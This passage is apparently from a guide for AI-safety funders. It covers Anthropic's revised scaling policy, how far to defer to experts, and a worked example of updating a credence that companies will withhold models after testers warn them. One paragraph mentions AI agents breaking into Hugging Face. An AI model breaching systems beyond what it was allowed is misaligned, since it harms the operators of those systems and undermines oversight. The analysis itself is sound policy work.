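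Other assumptions failed. Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous and so help persuade governments and competitors to act, but models came close to a threshold and nobody could tell whether they had crossed it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are. Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some safeguards for future models looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

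The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires the company to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances.

#### The company's reasons and the critics' answer

An Anthropic executive gave a blunter reason, that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign and had pushed for it for about a year, puts more weight on flaws in the original policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he denies that the company had only just realised regulation was unlikely. He argues that rigid promises can tie a company to measures that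 turn out to do little for safety, and that people then follow the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable. He also thinks that if one company paused while the evidence was ambiguous, others would accuse it of crying wolf.

Critics answer that this is exactly when a promise matters. As Karnofsky describes their view, they expect companies to do the wrong thing under pressure and want to bind them beforehand, because a flexible policy leaves room for motivated reasoning. He considers that fair up to a point. He also reports that the old policy put distorting pressure on the company's assessment of risk. That supports removing a rule that gave staff a reason to understate danger, but it also suggests that they might understate it more comfortably under a flexible rule.

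The two sides disagree about what the original promise was for. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with METR, writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and quotes a passage from METR's first post that let a company continue if its competitors rushed ahead. *Have we already lost?* quotes a different passage from the original post, which expected companies to halt development when they found dangerous capabilities. Both passages are genuine. There would be less to argue about if a company listed its assumptions next to its promise and stated the conditions under which it would withdraw the promise.

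Anthropic revised its decision as well as its language. It rejected defining the future safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, which would have kept the promise in name only. But the failed assumptions did not determine the direction of the change. If nobody can tell when a model crosses a threshold, one company might drop the automatic pause, while a more cautious one might pause earlier, when it can no longer show that the model is safe. Anthropic took the cautious course with its existing safeguards, which it switched on in May 2025 despite the uncertainty. Those safeguards were a reasonable burden, whereas Karnofsky thought meeting the next level might require a pause of years.

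The decision seems to have come mostly from experience inside the company, along with political events. Anthropic stood to gain commercially from the result, so people who did not should check its account of the reasons. The decision is also unlikely to be its last. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, so a funder whose plan depends on a company's policy has to keep checking it for changes.

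### How far should an expert's word move a planner?

A planner can revise an assumption because an expert gives a convincing reason or because the expert tends to be right. Suppose a former lawyer for an AI company tells a funder that contracts with business customers oblige the company to release its model on time. If the funder can read a contract, it should revise its view according to what the contract requires, and not revise it further because a lawyer made the claim. If the contracts are secret, the funder has only the lawyer's word, and has to consider whether the lawyer saw the relevant contracts and has any reason to exaggerate.

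The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to repeated claims by researchers at AI companies that automated AI research is close, because if nobody at those companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. But many other researchers expect it later, so the project gives the claims much less weight than a measured trend.

It helps to keep two estimates. An *independent impression* is what someone believes based on the evidence and arguments they have examined themselves. An *all-things-considered view* also gives weight to other people's disagreement. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast shows the difference. The simple version of the group's new method takes the number of times faster programmers work with AI, subtracts one, and estimates how long the result takes to double. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested to him a doubling time of about three and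 a half months, but he used five, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. He estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast and has to make them 20 times as fast, so the result must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Deferring therefore makes his forecast date about six months later.

Kokotajlo reports estimates from both before and after adjusting for other people's views, so a reader can undo the adjustment. If advisers report only their adjusted estimates, averaging them counts some opinions twice. Suppose three advisers privately think an assumption is 80%, 20% and 20% likely to be true, an average of 40%. If the first moves halfway towards the other two before answering, the funder hears 50%, 20% and 20%, and the average falls to 30% although nobody has learned anything about the world. The funder should ask for independent impressions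 and do the averaging itself.

People can also defer to others without choosing to. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were selected for believing in them. By mid-2024 his median had moved from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. They may have given him good arguments, but he says he has forgotten exactly why he changed his mind, so he can no longer check.

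#### Moving towards the last adviser

The order of conversations can matter as much as their content. Suppose the funder starts at 50% and moves halfway towards each adviser it meets. If the first says 20% and the second says 80%, the funder ends at 57.5%. In the opposite order, it ends at 42.5%. The last adviser counts for half the result, no matter how many came before. The funder can avoid this by collecting all the answers first and combining them in one step.

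A funder can multiply the odds it gives an assumption by how strongly each piece of evidence favours that assumption, and the result is the same in any order. This works only if the funder counts each argument once, however many advisers repeat it.

Some changes in forecasts are just noise. One forecaster posted a set of dates under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), then corrected several after thinking more carefully, and remarked that the views weren't very stable. A planner who reacts to every such change will keep restarting programmes that take years. It is better to decide in advance how large a change must be to alter the plan.

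Events can be as hard to weigh as people's opinions. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its author had read arguments about AI risk for years and found some intellectually convincing, but did little about them until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If those arguments had already led the author to expect such incidents, this one should have changed their probabilities only slightly. The breach may have made an existing belief easier to act on, which is useful but different from learning that the danger is greater. A funder that doubles a budget after frightening news should ask which number on its list of assumptions the news has changed.

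### The funder's record

In January 2027, the invented funder writes down what it has learned about its second assumption, after consulting several people, including a former release manager. The manager, the dates and the probabilities are also invented.

| Entry | What the funder writes |
|---|---|
| Assumption | If an outside tester warns a company in writing, before release, that a model exceeds a danger threshold in the company's own policy, the company will hold the model back until the tester confirms a fix |
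| Prior credence | 50% |
| Strongest objection | Testers can seldom show that a model has clearly crossed a threshold, and executives with a fixed launch date will treat the doubt as permission to release |
| Evidence behind it | Anthropic reports that its own thresholds proved ambiguous. The release manager says the company set launch dates before testing began, and only two executives could move them |
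| Evidence against it | Anthropic added safeguards while still uncertain, and Google reduced a dangerous behaviour after an outside warning. Neither had to give up a profitable model |
| New credence | 25% |
| Changed decision | Keep the current testing grants, but require testers and companies to agree beforehand what result counts as crossing the threshold. Spend the next $1 million on training government inspectors instead of on more tests |
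| Signpost | Companies hold back a model in at least three of the first five cases where the funder's testers send a written warning |
| Review date | 31 January 2028, or earlier if a company changes the relevant part of its policy |

The new credence comes from a rough judgement that the funder was three times as likely to hear this evidence if the assumption is false as if it is true. That turns even odds into odds of 1 to 3, or a credence of 25%. The judgement already includes both Anthropic's report and the manager's story, so the funder should not lower its credence again when the next adviser mentions them.

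The plan works with probability *d* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*], where *d* stands for detection, *c* for the company and *g* for the government. The funder still puts *d* at 0.7 and *g* at 0.4. To see why the decision changes, suppose another $1 million could raise *d* by 0.05 if spent on tests, or *g* by 0.1 if spent on inspectors.

| Credence that companies act | Gain from more tests | Gain from inspectors |
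|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 40% | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 25% | 2.75 points | 5.25 points |

The two grants were equally good at the prior credence, and any fall in *c* makes the inspectors the better grant. The funder therefore only needs to be confident that the objection justified lowering *c*. It doesn't need to know whether 25% is more accurate than 40%.

The signpost can distinguish the old credence from the new one fairly well. If companies delay release after half of the warnings, there is a 50% chance of at least three delays in five warnings. If they delay after a quarter of them, the chance is about 10%. The cases are not fully independent, since several warnings may go to one company. The funder should write down how it will count a company that quietly fixes the problem and releases on schedule. As the assumption is worded, this counts as a delay only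 if the tester confirmed the fix before release. If the testers have sent fewer than five warnings by the review date, the funder should ask whether the models were safe, the tests missed the danger, or the testers were reluctant to put a warning in writing.

The choice depends much more on what the inspectors would achieve. If training them raised *g* by only 0.05, the gain would be about 2.6 points, slightly less than the gain from more tests. In its next consultation, the funder should therefore ask people who have worked for regulators how much difference trained inspectors would make.
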